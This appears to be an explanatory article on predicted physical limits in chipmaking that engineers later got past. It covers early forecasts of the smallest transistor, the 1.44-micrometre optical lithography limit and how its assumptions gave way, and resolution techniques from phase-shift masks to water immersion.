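# Predicted physical limits in technology that engineers found ways around

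## What a forecast of a physical limit consists of

A physical limit on a technology is a point past which, according to some argument from physics, a measure of the technology's performance cannot improve. The measure might be the width of the finest line that a machine can print on a chip, or the number of bits that fit on a square inch of disk. Engineers have published forecasts of such limits since at least the early 1960s. Many were about electronics, where performance grew exponentially for so long that people kept asking when it had to stop. Some of the forecasts held, but others failed badly, and the technology kept improving for decades past its predicted limit. *The Future of Solid-State Electronics* (Keyes, 1992), a review by an IBM physicist, had already described how researchers kept looking for an insurmountable obstacle and how, when they proposed one, somebody often found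 a way around it.

A *wall* is the point at which a forecaster expects a physical limit to stop a technology from improving. *Circumvention* is improvement past that point, and it usually comes from changing something the forecaster had held fixed.

### The four parts

A forecast of a physical limit consists of a physical law, values for the quantities in that law, an assumed design, and an assumption about what users need or will pay for. Forecasters normally state the law and the values, but they often leave the two assumptions unstated, probably because everyone in the field makes the same ones at the time.

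Sailing ships are a simple example. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) reports that the consultant Richard Foster argued in 1986 that however much shipbuilders refine a sailing ship, its speed is limited by how efficiently sails turn wind into motion. The law concerns the energy in moving air. The values include wind strength, sail area and hull drag. The design is a ship with sails, and the condition is that owners want more speed and will pay for the rigging and crew this takes. A steamship does not break the law. Whether it circumvents the limit depends on whether the forecast was about the speed of sailing ships or of ships in general, and a forecaster who does not specify which can claim to have been right either way.

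The values assumed in a forecast can make it as wrong as the assumed design can. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments gave an example in 2001, in the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. A transistor is a switch that turns on at a threshold voltage. If its gate (the electrode that controls the switch) is too short, that voltage drops sharply and the switch becomes unreliable. With one set of materials and thicknesses, the drop begins at a gate length of about 50 nanometres, and with a better set, at about 20. Someone who calculated with the first set would have put the limit at a gate length about two and a half times too long, without making any mistake in the physics.

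### Limits of nature, of a design and of cost

A *limit of nature* follows from physical or mathematical law and applies to every design. For example, SpaceRef's *A map for the future* describes work by James Meindl and Jeffrey Davis of Georgia Tech, who found that the least energy needed to make a distinguishable switch between 0 and 1 depends only on the absolute temperature. A *limit of a design* holds only while engineers keep a particular architecture, material or parameter value. One common type of silicon transistor has a minimum workable thickness for its base layer, but Keyes showed that silicon carbide would allow a far thinner one. A *limit of cost* is a point past which improvement is possible but nobody will pay for it. Doering gave the example of a chip that a company makes in small numbers, where the rising price of the masks that carry the pattern can make a finer version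 more expensive than the old one.

Real lists of limits mix the three. A National Academies chapter on chip integration arranges the limits on electronics in levels, from theoretical to practical. One level includes the shortest channel a transistor can have and still work as a switch. The next includes the industry's standard supply voltages, which may keep circuits from reaching their theoretical best. Manufacturers set these standards by agreement and could in principle change them.

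Some limits of a design are hard to get around, though. Early in the history of solid-state electronics, Edward Johnson pointed out that an electron needs at least the time L/v_max to cross a distance L, where v_max is its top speed in the material. For a given voltage V, engineers cannot make L smaller than V/F_max, where F_max is the electric field at which the material breaks down. Together, these constraints cap the product of a transistor's voltage and its highest useful frequency at F_max·v_max/2π, about 2 × 10¹¹ volts per second in silicon. This is a limit of a design because both constants are properties of silicon. Keyes wrote that in almost thirty years nobody had found a way around it. Other materials have better constants, but he thought that the industry had invested too much in silicon to switch soon.

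### Moore's law and the S-curve

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* recounts that Gordon Moore, then at the chipmaker Fairchild, drew the trend line through five data points in 1965. He extended it ten years ahead at one doubling a year, a thousandfold increase. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and according to the Electrochemical Society the industry averaged almost exactly that pace until 2001. Smaller transistors account for most of this growth. By Keyes's figures, the smallest printable feature halved every five years, which doubles the number that fit on a given area every two and a half. Larger chips and tighter layouts accounted for the rest. Nothing in physics requires the trend. Carver Mead, the Caltech professor who popularised the name,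 told Courtland in *Q&A* that it is a law about people, who put in the effort because they believe the next step will work. The trend line also includes no limit, so anyone who wanted to forecast one had to derive it from something else.

The technology S-curve, or life cycle, plots a technology's performance against the time and money that people have put into it. Progress is slow at first, then steep once an industry settles on a dominant design, then slow again as that design nears its limit. Foster held that physics determines the height of the upper plateau, so a forecaster could work it out while the curve was still climbing. Devendra Sahal had made a related claim in 1985, that engineers develop a design mostly by changing its scale or adding complexity, and that past some point it becomes too large, too small or too complicated to work.

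Henderson tested the idea against the history of the machines that print chips and concluded that the curve describes a technology's progress well in hindsight but predicts it badly. She also collected older counterexamples. Gas lighting improved so much after electric light appeared that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young company, and home iceboxes got dramatically better when refrigerators arrived. Drawing on Clayton Christensen's work on disk drives, she adds that when managers believe a component is near its limit, they move their budget to a rival technology, and progress on the component slows for lack of funding. So when a technology stops improving where someone predicted it would, that is weaker evidence of a physical limit than it seems.

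### Two forecasts of the smallest transistor

Wallmark and Marcus, two engineers at RCA Laboratories, estimated in *Maximum packing density and minimum size of semiconductor devices* (1961) that at most about ten billion components could ever fit into a cubic inch, which gives each component a cube 12 micrometres on a side. They wrote that, as far as the devices themselves were concerned, "the end of the road to smaller size has already been reached". The full paper, *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices* (1962), gave the minimum as a cube of about ten micrometres, within a factor of two to five of the working region of many transistors of the day. A chart in *Microelectronics Circa 1963*, an article by a Fairchild author in Electronics World (1963), showed their limit as a ceiling some twenty times above the density of the human brain.

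The ten-micrometre figure was based on four effects: random variation in the material, the finest detail that fabrication methods could produce, heat, and damage from cosmic rays. It was calculated for a computer of 100,000 components that had to run for a month between failures. The word "nonredundant" in the title means that the machine has no spare parts, so a single dead component counts as a failure of the whole. A month between failures for the machine therefore requires an average of 100,000 months, or over 8,000 years, for each component.

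The random variation comes from doping. Engineers add impurity atoms to silicon to give it charge carriers, and the atoms land at random. If a region of a transistor contains n impurity atoms on average, the actual count typically differs from n by about √n, which is 1 percent of the total for 10,000 atoms and about 3 percent for 1,000. Sugano (1975), in *Physical and Technological Limits in Size of Semiconductor Devices*, applied this to a circuit that can tolerate a deviation of 10 percent. With 1,000 atoms, about two regions in a thousand fall outside the tolerance. With 10,000 atoms, fewer than one in a hundred million do. The RCA computer would have roughly 200 bad transistors in the first case and none in the second, so each transistor has to be big enough to hold several thousand impurity atoms.

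How big that is depends on the doping concentration and the tolerance for deviation, both of which engineers choose. Sugano considered carrier concentrations from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ per cubic centimetre. At the low end of that range, 10,000 dopant atoms take up a cube 2.2 micrometres on a side, and at the high end, 0.22 micrometres. The number of atoms required falls with the square of the tolerance, so a circuit that tolerates a deviation of 20 percent needs a quarter as many atoms as one that tolerates 10 percent. The scatter itself is a limit of nature, but the size that Wallmark and Marcus derived from it was not, because it also depended on these choices.

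The second forecast began when Moore asked Mead whether tunnelling would limit how small a transistor could get. Mead was studying tunnelling, the quantum effect by which electrons pass through a thin insulating layer that ought to stop them, and he worked out the answer with his graduate student Bruce Hoeneisen. In *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics*, which appeared in print in 1972, Hoeneisen and Mead (1971) examined the MOS transistor, which later became the standard type in computers. In this transistor, current runs from a source to a drain through a channel in the silicon. A thin layer of oxide separates the channel from the gate above it, and a voltage on the gate opens the channel.

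Their limit works as follows. Around the source and the drain there is a layer of silicon with no mobile charge, and its thickness w obeys

w² = 2εV/(Ne)

where V is the voltage across the layer, N the density of impurity atoms, e the charge of the electron and ε a constant of the material. If the channel is so short that the layers from the two ends meet, current flows whatever the gate does, and the transistor no longer switches off. Engineers call this punch-through. With one volt and 10¹⁷ impurity atoms per cubic centimetre each layer in silicon is about 0.11 micrometres thick, so two of them already use up more than 0.2 micrometres. Lowering V helps only so far, because a silicon switch needs a sizeable fraction of a volt to work at all. Raising N makes the layers thinner, but then the gate has to act more strongly on the silicon, which calls for a thinner oxide, and an oxide that is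 too thin breaks down or lets electrons tunnel through. So the thinnest usable oxide sets the heaviest usable doping, and the doping sets the shortest channel. Sugano, following the same argument, took 5 nanometres as the thinnest oxide and got a channel of 0.2 micrometres. Mead remembered the answer as 150 nanometres, about a hundredth of what anybody had thought possible.

The two forecasts are closer than those figures suggest, because ten micrometres was the side of a whole device and 150 nanometres is the length of one part of a device. A square centimetre would hold a million devices ten micrometres square, while Hoeneisen and Mead expected at most ten million to a hundred million transistors in the same area. Their density limit was still ten to a hundred times higher.

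The physics of random doping had not changed in the ten years between the two forecasts, and both took account of it. Wallmark and Marcus listed it first among their effects. Hoeneisen and Mead found it less severe than oxide breakdown for the MOS transistor, but in *Limitations in Microelectronics*, their companion paper on the older bipolar type, they counted it among the things that set the minimum size. The choice of transistor therefore explains part of the gap between the forecasts, but manufacturing probably explains more. Wallmark and Marcus treated the resolution of fabrication methods as a fundamental physical phenomenon, like cosmic rays, and required every one of 100,000 parts to come out right. Hoeneisen and Mead started from a single transistor, asked at what size it would stop switching, and only then checked whether anyone could make it. They judged that patterning with electron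 beams would be precise enough. Specialists still disagreed about which limit was most serious, and three years after the MOS paper came out, Sugano ranked the scatter in doping first.

The warning about cosmic rays was sound, incidentally. By the mid-1970s they were upsetting circuits on satellites.

The minimum transistor size that Hoeneisen and Mead predicted lasted about thirty years. In 2001, according to Doering, transistors in production had gates of about 70 nanometres, and Intel had demonstrated an experimental one with a 30-nanometre channel and an oxide only 0.8 nanometres thick, less than three layers of atoms. He expected chips to reach a hundred million transistors per square centimetre by 2003, the top of the range that Hoeneisen and Mead had thought possible. Electrons tunnel through an oxide that thin, and Doering said that no insulator can prevent it. Chipmakers, however,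 had changed the forecast's condition by accepting more leakage in exchange for speed, and they sold families of transistors that balanced the two differently. The smallest transistor worth buying therefore depends on the product. A customer whose product plugs into the wall may care little about the power it wastes on standby, while one who makes hand-held devices needs to conserve the battery.

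## Why experts expected optical lithography to stop at about one micrometre

Chipmakers must print finer patterns to make smaller transistors. Since the 1960s they have printed patterns mainly with light, a process called optical lithography. From the mid-1970s on, experts repeatedly predicted that light would soon be too coarse. Their best-documented forecast put the limit at 1.44 micrometres, but by 2007 chipmakers were using light to print 45-nanometre features, about thirty times finer.

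### How light prints a pattern

A chip factory coats a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with resist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. Light then shines through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and reaches the resist only where the mask is clear. The factory strips away the exposed resist and uses the rest as a stencil for the next step, such as depositing a layer of metal. Henderson reports that a chip may need twenty rounds of these steps, and each layer has to line up precisely with the one below. A machine called an aligner positions the mask and exposes the wafer. In the late 1960s, an aligner cost a few thousand dollars and printed features 10 to 15 micrometres across.

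The first aligners pressed the mask against the wafer, which damaged both. Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography* describes two remedies from the 1970s. Proximity printers left a tiny gap between mask and wafer, and projection aligners used mirrors to cast an image of the mask onto the wafer from further away. With projection, the finest printable line depends on how sharp an image the optics can form.

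Light spreads out when it passes through a narrow opening, so the image of a thin line is always somewhat blurred. The narrowest line that a projection aligner can print has the width

R = k1 × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light. NA is the numerical aperture, a number for how wide a cone of light the lens or mirror system collects. The factor k1 gathers the effects of the mask, the illumination, the resist and the control of the process. Engineers can therefore print finer lines by shortening the wavelength, raising the numerical aperture or lowering k1.

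The image is sharp only within a short distance above and below the plane of best focus. This distance is the depth of focus:

DOF = k2 × λ / NA²

Henderson gives the constant k2 as 0.5. Manufacturers need some depth of focus because wafers aren't perfectly flat and machines don't focus perfectly. Halving the wavelength halves both the line width and the depth of focus. Doubling the numerical aperture also halves the line width, but it cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. In the late 1970s, this made a shorter wavelength look like the only practical way to print finer lines.

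### The forecast of 1.44 micrometres

Henderson reconstructed the calculation behind the forecasts that experts began to make with confidence in 1977. Chipmakers at the time wanted a depth of focus about three times the width of the line. Dividing the second formula by the first removes the wavelength:

DOF / R = k2 / (k1 × NA)

Experts took k1 to be about 1. With k2 at 0.5, the ratio of depth of focus to minimum feature size is 0.5/NA, which is at least 3 only if the numerical aperture (NA) is about 0.167 or lower.

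The machines of the day seemed to confirm this figure. The dominant design, the scanning projection aligner, formed its image with mirrors and was very difficult to build with a numerical aperture above 0.167. Lenses could in principle do better, but experts thought lens-making was a mature science with little room for improvement.

The remaining way to print narrower lines was to shorten the wavelength. The mercury lamps in use gave most of their light at 436 nanometres, and 0.436/0.167 gives a line width of 2.6 micrometres. Experts doubted that anyone could use wavelengths much below 240 nanometres, in the deep ultraviolet. At 240 nanometres, the same calculation gives 1.44 micrometres. They expected aligners using X-rays or electron beams to take over by the end of the 1980s.

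### How the assumptions gave way

Engineers first replaced the mirrors with a lens. In a stepper, the lens projects the pattern onto a small part of the wafer, and the machine then moves the wafer and repeats the exposure until it has covered the whole surface. Because the lens covers only a small field, it can have a larger aperture. It can also shrink the image, so the pattern on the mask can be five or ten times larger than the one on the chip, which makes the mask much easier to produce.

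Henderson dates these machines to 1978 and their wide acceptance to 1980. But Lin, an engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, writes in his 2007 history *Marching of the microlithography horses* that Canon introduced a stepper with an aperture of 0.31 in 1975. If so, a lens with almost twice the supposed maximum aperture already existed when experts made the forecast. It may not have looked like a serious competitor, because it covered a field only 10 millimetres square, while the mirror machines exposed an entire wafer in one scan. Nikon and Canon repeatedly improved their lens designs in the early 1980s, and apertures rose above 0.4 by the end of the decade.

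Larger apertures were useful only if chipmakers could tolerate less depth of focus. They put more and more work into managing focus, until leading manufacturers accepted a depth of focus equal to the line width instead of three times as large. By the formula above, this allows an aperture of 0.5.

k1 turned out to be a variable that summarised how well a particular factory's process worked, which nobody understood in much detail. Better resists, tighter process control and finer alignment lowered it to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 in laboratories. The table shows the effect of each change at the shortest wavelength the forecasters thought usable.

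| | NA | k1 | Finest line at 240 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 µm |
| Depth of focus equal to line width | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 µm |
| The same, with k1 as in production around 1990 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 µm |
| The same, with k1 as in research around 1990 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 µm |

Together the changes moved the limit by a factor of six, and none of that came from the wavelength, which the experts had regarded as the barrier. The industry passed 1.44 micrometres without deep-ultraviolet light. By 1987, according to Lin, most chip production used steppers that resolved a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated lines) of 0.75 micrometres. Deep-ultraviolet lasers reached factories only around 1989. They spread slowly because 248-nanometre light required a new lens material and an entirely new kind of resist. According to Semiconductor Digest, the machines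 that used these lasers took twelve years from their launch to dominate the market.

### Why the experts were so sure

Henderson had unusually good evidence on this industry. She collected the research costs and sales of every product that aligner makers developed between 1962 and 1986. She also interviewed more than a hundred people between March 1987 and May 1988, including, where she could, the senior design engineer on each project. She then sent her history of each company to the people she had interviewed so that they could correct it.

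She concluded that the limit of optical lithography depended on physics, but also on the quality of components such as lenses, on related technologies such as masks and resists, and on what users needed and could manage. Engineers had spent years improving one design in small steps. They had become so used to what they knew about lenses, resists and customers that they mistook current performance for an absolute limit. The forecast of 1.44 micrometres therefore applied only to a particular design and relied on an assumption about users.

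She also pointed out that the forecast could easily have looked correct. If X-ray or electron-beam machines had taken over on schedule, historians could have described optical lithography as moving steadily to shorter wavelengths until it reached the limit given by the formula, and nobody would have had a reason to examine the 3:1 focus ratio.

Her study covers only one industry, which she wrote about because its forecasts had failed, so it cannot establish how often such forecasts fail. She also conducted the interviews after the first forecast had gone wrong, when people may have remembered their earlier reasoning selectively. The predictions themselves are on record, however, because the trade press published them at the time.

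### The successors that did not take over

Electron beams had by far the finest resolution. Pease (2005), in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, recalls that researchers used them to draw lines less than 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and to make a 10-nanometre feature three years later. Optical lithography had not matched that resolution in production forty years later.

Electron beams were slow because they had to draw a pattern piece by piece, while light exposes the whole pattern at once. Packing more electrons into the beam does not solve this, because they repel one another. Chip History's *Historical Perspectives* (1999) cites a 1980 cost model in which a machine had to process 20 wafers an hour to be worth buying. In 1981 Hewlett-Packard announced an electron-beam machine that would process 30, but it managed between one and three. IBM promised 10 to 20 for its machine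 and got one or two. The equipment maker ETEC promised 20 in 1984 and eventually lowered the specification to one, according to Chip History. By 1991, optical machines could process 30 to 50 wafers an hour.

Electron beams became the standard way to make masks for optical lithography, the technology they were expected to replace. Speed matters less in mask-making because one mask can print many wafers.

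X-ray lithography was also disappointing, and it cost more. Lithographers used wavelengths of about one nanometre, which almost nothing bends or reflects, so they could not focus the X-rays with a lens. Instead, the X-rays cast a shadow of the mask onto a wafer a few tens of micrometres behind it. In *X-Ray Lithography For Integrated Circuits*, McCoy (1977) judged the method good enough for features of 1 to 5 micrometres. Finer features were harder because nobody could yet align the layers to a tenth of a micrometre and there was no ready source of intense, parallel X-rays.

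The best X-ray source was a synchrotron, a ring in which magnets bend the path of fast electrons so that they give off X-rays. Physics Today's *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X-Ray Lithography* surveyed the spending in 1991. IBM put the cost of its X-ray facility in East Fishkill, New York, at about $100 million. The US Defense Department was spending $32.5 million on a ring at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a consortium of 13 Japanese companies had a budget of $100 million, most of it from the government. By 1994, Henderson writes, IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

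X-ray lithography had some success. In 1989 IBM made a simple working circuit with half-micrometre features, using X-rays for all ten exposures. After five years of running the company's facility, IBM staff still argued in Semiconductor Digest that X-rays were the best option for future manufacturing. The Chip Insider's *IBM using 1X x-ray lithography* (April 1998) reported that the company was printing one layer of its 0.15-micrometre PowerPC processors with X-rays, though with an alignment error of 50 nanometres, which was marginal for features of that size.

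The main obstacle to X-ray lithography was the mask. Without a lens to shrink the image, the pattern on the mask had to be as small as the pattern on the chip, and every error on it went onto the wafer at full size. Lin calculated that, with equally careful mask-making, the combined error in line width would be 17 percent for a mask the same size as the chip pattern and 9 percent for one four times larger. X-ray masks were also thin membranes, because ordinary mask glass blocks X-rays, and the materials engineers developed for them were not rigid enough. In *X-ray lithography*, Peckerar and Maldonado (1993) called the need for a defect-free mask of this kind the major barrier to near-term success.

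A chipmaker using synchrotrons also could not add machines one at a time as it needed them, because a ring cost $20 million to $25 million and came with about 20 beam lines, each of which needed its own stepper.

These problems might have been acceptable if optical lithography had stopped at one micrometre, as people expected when synchrotron research began, but it kept improving. The first X-ray aligners aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 a machine had to get close to 0.1 micrometres to be worth switching to. A retrospective on SemiWiki attributes X-ray lithography's failure to the synchrotron, the full-size mask and, above all, the false belief that optical lithography could not get below 0.25 micrometres.

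Pease concluded that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it. Electron beams had at least ten times the resolution of optical lithography but did not displace it, so "better" must also include speed and cost. He applied the same rule to extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light of 13.5 nanometres, and said that continuing to pursue it was irrational. Chipmakers later adopted EUV for their most advanced products, so the rule is a poor guide to which new technologies will fail.

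X-ray lithography may get another chance. The American startup Substrate has printed 12-nanometre features with X-rays, but as of 2025 it had not yet shown that it could do this at factory volumes (Patel, Koch and colleagues, *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, 2025).

### The forecasts that followed

Experts made similar forecasts before and after the one of 1.44 micrometres. Lin quotes a 1975 paper in which Donald Herriott wrote that diffraction generally limited optical methods to lines wider than 5 micrometres in practical production. Lin thinks Herriott must have had proximity printing in mind, with a wide gap between mask and wafer. Another paper in the same journal issue demonstrated half-micrometre features with deep-ultraviolet light. In *The Development of Device Lithography* (1983), Herriott described optical machines for one-micrometre features and called optical systems the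 only candidates for high-volume production.

The next popular limit was one micrometre. Doering told the National Academies that engineers were predicting it when he joined Texas Instruments and chips had features of about 2 micrometres. The predicted limit then moved to half a micrometre, but Tech Monitor's *Why Oxford Instruments is much nearer the day when its synchrotron ship* reported that optical lithography did not end there as predicted.

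When Henderson wrote in 1994, experts had lowered their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 micrometres. At the industry's pace, that gave optical lithography another three or four years at the leading edge. A year later, in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) saw no way for conventional optics to get past 0.18 micrometres. He conceded that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but thought the materials problems were fundamental this time, because almost everything absorbs light at the wavelengths needed for finer lines.

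Engineers got past these limits too. By 2001, Doering reported, features had shrunk to about 0.1 micrometres and the industry was still using light. It had moved to shorter wavelengths after all, and it also found ways to print lines much narrower than the wavelength, including phase-shift masks and, later, a layer of water under the lens. In an abstract for a 2026 workshop, Ronald Goossens puts k1 below 0.30 for the most critical layers, compared with about 1 in the early days.

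Lin's account of his own forecasts shows that even an optimist who knew the formulas well underestimated how far optical lithography could go. In 1987, when factories were printing at 0.75 micrometres, he wrote that a resolution of 0.18 micrometres was "not impossible". His estimate was too cautious because he did not foresee that chipmakers would start to polish each wafer flat between layers, which cut the depth of focus they needed from 650 nanometres to less than 200. Because depth of focus falls with the square of the aperture, that change alone allows an aperture about 1.8 times larger at the same wavelength, and lines finer by the same factor.

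His next forecast, 130 nanometres, assumed a wavelength of 193 nanometres, an aperture of 0.65 and a k1 of 0.44. He had again overestimated the depth of focus chipmakers would need and underestimated the lenses, whose apertures reached 0.93 in air. By 2007 he had lowered his forecast to a half-pitch of 19 nanometres, about a tenth of the light's wavelength.

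## Printing features smaller than the wavelength of the light

Chipmakers first printed lines narrower than the wavelength of their light when that wavelength was 365 nanometres. *Optical lithography* (Lin, 2006) gives an aperture of 0.55 and a k1 of 0.5 for that step, which imply a half-pitch of about 330 nanometres. By 2008, according to *Immersion lithography* (Owa and Nagasaka, 2008), factories were mass-producing chips with a half-pitch of 45 nanometres. They used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, more than four times the half-pitch. The half-pitch had shrunk by a factor of 7.4. The shorter wavelength accounts for a factor of 1.9, and larger apertures and a lower k1 account for the remaining factor of 3.9.

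### Why k1 cannot go below 0.25

A mask with evenly spaced lines splits the light that passes through it into separate beams, which physicists call diffraction orders. The zeroth order continues straight ahead. The two first orders leave on either side of it at an angle θ, where

sin θ = λ / p

and p is the pitch, the distance from one line to the next, or twice the half-pitch. (The formula uses the pitch on the wafer, so the lens's reduction drops out.) The lens brings the beams back together on the wafer, where they interfere and produce light and dark lines. A single beam would light the wafer evenly, so at least two have to get through the lens.

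Finer lines send the first orders out at wider angles, and a lens accepts only beams whose angle to its axis has a sine of NA or less. If the light falls straight onto the mask, the zeroth order passes through the centre of the lens, and the first orders get through only if λ/p is no larger than NA. The smallest pitch is then λ/NA, so the smallest half-pitch is 0.5λ/NA and k1 is 0.5.

The lens can do twice as well if two neighbouring orders pass through it at opposite edges. The sines of their angles then differ by 2NA instead of NA, so the smallest pitch is λ/(2NA), and the half-pitch is

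R = 0.25 × λ / NA

The physical limit on k1 is 0.25, but only for a single exposure of a regular pattern. No mask or lamp can lower this limit, because two beams that both pass through the lens can't be further apart than its edges.

### Phase-shift masks

In 1982, Marc Levenson, a physicist who worked at IBM, and two colleagues published one way of getting the beams to the edges. Others had thought of it earlier. Levenson's *Wavefront Engineering for Photolithography* (1993) cites a Japanese patent from 1980 and an East German patent from 1976, which covered a very similar mask for optical data storage and character recognition.

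Light leaves all the openings in an ordinary mask in step. Some of it spreads into the dark lines between the openings, and because the waves from either side are in step, their amplitudes add. Resist responds to the light's intensity, which is the square of its amplitude. If the light from each of two neighbouring openings reaches the middle of the dark line with 0.4 of its full amplitude, the sum is 0.8 and the intensity is 0.64, so a line that should be dark gets almost two-thirds of the full intensity.

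A phase-shift mask has a transparent layer over every second opening, just thick enough to delay the light by half a wavelength. In the middle of the dark line between two neighboring openings, the light from them has amplitudes of +0.4 and −0.4, which cancel. Even when the image is badly blurred, the wave is positive on one side of the line and negative on the other, so it has to pass through zero in between.

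The diffraction orders give the same result. The pattern repeats every second opening, which doubles its period and halves the sines of the angles at which the first orders leave. The zeroth order disappears because light from the positive and negative openings cancels. The two remaining beams leave on either side of the axis and, at the finest pitch, pass through opposite edges of the lens.

Levenson put the typical gain in useful resolution at 50 percent. In a comparison at Hitachi, 0.3-micrometre lines printed with a phase-shift mask were clearly better than 0.4-micrometre lines printed without one. Depth of focus also improved, because the waves cancel even when the focus is imperfect.

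Phase shifting is harder to use on chips than on gratings. Wherever a shifted area of the mask meets an unshifted one, the light cancels and prints a dark line, and an unwanted line can cause a short circuit on the finished chip. Some shapes also make a consistent choice of phases impossible. An opaque T, for example, has clear areas above the bar and on each side of the stem. Each of these three areas should have the opposite phase to the other two, but there are only two phases.

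In 1993 nobody had a generally useful algorithm for laying out such masks. A factory could erase the unwanted lines with a second exposure through another mask, which was affordable for simple circuits. Mask-makers could instead change the phase in steps of 60 degrees, so that the boundary printed only faintly. They also developed a weaker kind of phase-shift mask, whose dark areas let through a little light with reversed phase. It was easier to design and sharpened the edges of lines, but improved resolution less.

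### Off-axis illumination

Nikon and Canon got the beams to the edges of the lens by tilting the light instead of changing the mask. When light reaches the mask at a slant, the zeroth order enters the lens near one edge and one of the first orders enters near the opposite edge. The other first order misses the lens, but the image can form without it. Both companies lit the mask from four directions at once so that horizontal and vertical lines benefited equally.

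This method works with an ordinary mask and creates no phase conflicts. But features at 45 degrees print worse than under normal illumination, so designers have to avoid fine diagonal lines. Levenson warned that they also have to avoid small isolated lines. Contrast is also lower than with a phase-shift mask, because the zeroth order is stronger than the first and the two cannot cancel completely.

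### Proximity correction

Sharp corners depend on higher diffraction orders, which a lens working near its limit doesn't collect. Corners therefore print rounded and lines print too short, by amounts that depend on nearby features. Optical proximity correction compensates by distorting the mask. Mask-makers lengthen the line ends and add small protrusions to the corners so that the printed shape is close to the intended one.

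Process engineers had long made informal corrections of this kind, often without telling the circuit designers. Levenson describes how Avideh Zakhor and Yong Liu at Berkeley automated the job. Their program repeatedly altered the mask and simulated the image until it matched the target as closely as possible. For a simple elbow-shaped feature, the best mask had many detached specks around the elbow, each too small to print by itself. At the time, the simulations were too slow for areas larger than a few square micrometres. Later programs optimised the shape of the light source together with the mask, as New Electronics' *The measures chip makers are taking to continue to use 193nm lithography* explains.

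Proximity correction lets factories print irregular circuits at values of k1 that would otherwise suit little except gratings, though the bound of 0.25 still applies. Lin writes that a k1 of 0.8 needed no correction and that 0.5 to 0.6 rarely needed any. With heavy correction, phase-shift masks and off-axis light, manufacturers reached 0.4 for logic chips and 0.35 for memory. They could go lower for memory because they print far more chips from each memory mask, which justifies tailoring the optics to a single pattern.

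The chip industry's joint forecast, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, 2005 Edition, Lithography*, shows k1 falling over successive generations, from 0.51–0.64 at a half-pitch of 210 nanometres to 0.28–0.31 at 45 nanometres. Over the same generations, designers lost freedom in how they oriented lines and later in where they placed contacts. Masks also had to become more accurate. The roadmap's limit on errors in the width of isolated lines on certain masks fell from 9 nanometres in 1997 to 2.6 by 2005.

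### Water instead of a new wavelength

Around 2000, lithographers were nearing the limits of how far they could lower k1 or raise the numerical aperture. The numerical aperture is n × sin α, where α is the widest angle at which light converges on the wafer and n is the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer. Air has an index of 1, so a lens in air cannot have an aperture above 1. Lin judged an aperture of 0.93 already difficult and expensive, and raising it to 0.99 would have improved resolution by only 6 percent.

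The industry therefore planned to move to fluorine lasers, which have a wavelength of 157 nanometres, in about 2007. Few materials are transparent at such short wavelengths, and the lens-makers settled on crystals of calcium fluoride. *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003), an article in Opto & Laser Europe, reports what went wrong. The crystal is birefringent, meaning it refracts light differently depending on the light's polarisation, and this blurs the image. The birefringence turned out to be a property of calcium fluoride itself, though engineers had assumed that it came from stress in the crystal and that a stress-free one would solve the problem. Lens-makers could compensate by combining crystals in two different orientations, but good lens material took about three months to make, and development slipped by six to twelve months. The masks and their pellicles, the thin transparent films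 that keep dust off them, weren't ready either.

The alternative was to put water between the lens and the wafer. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 at 193 nanometres, so light that converges at the same angle as in a 0.93 lens gives an aperture of 1.34. The water also shortens the light's wavelength to 193/1.44, or 134 nanometres, which is less than 157. The frequency stays the same, so factories could keep their lasers, lens materials and masks, and much of what they knew about resists. λ/NA is 169 nanometres for a 157-nanometre machine with an aperture of 0.93, and 143 nanometres for a 193-nanometre machine with an aperture of 1.35. The 193-nanometre machine therefore prints lines about 15 percent finer at the same k1.

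Microscopists had long used immersion, and engineers had proposed it for lithography several times since the 1980s. By the end of the 1990s, according to Owa and Nagasaka, people had almost forgotten it because 157-nanometre light and other new technologies looked more promising. Switkes and Rothschild revived it in 2001, but as a way to extend 157-nanometre lithography. The next year they reported on purified water at 193 nanometres. In July 2002 Lin told more than 200 people at a workshop on 157-nanometre lithography that 193-nanometre light in water was more likely to succeed than 157-nanometre lithography.

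Intel dropped 157-nanometre lithography in May 2003, which surprised the industry because the company had been one of the technology's original champions. At that point Intel planned to stretch dry 193-nanometre machines to cover 2007 and then go to extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), without switching to immersion. Texas Instruments and IBM still publicly supported 157 nanometres, and the German lens-maker Schott insisted that it could deliver suitable lenses by 2007. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, 2003 Edition, Lithography* (2003) still included 157-nanometre machines but noted that immersion might delay them or make them unnecessary.

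IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* (2004) reports that industry leaders considered seven main contenders at a forum in Los Angeles on 28 and 29 January 2004 and agreed on 193-nanometre immersion for structures smaller than 60 nanometres. It was the conservative choice, because it required much smaller changes to manufacturing than the others. A Japanese consortium was still developing 157-nanometre lithography in August 2004, according to *193 nm Immersion Litho Continues to Pass Industry Scrutiny, Symposium Finds* (2004), but the 2005 roadmap no longer expected anyone to use it.

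So no law of physics ruled out 157-nanometre lithography, and engineers knew how to compensate for the flaw in the crystal, but the technology was late. Each new wavelength serves only a few generations of chips. Peter Silverman, Intel's director of lithography capital equipment development, pointed out in 2003 that the longer the machines were delayed, the fewer generations would be left over which to recover their cost.

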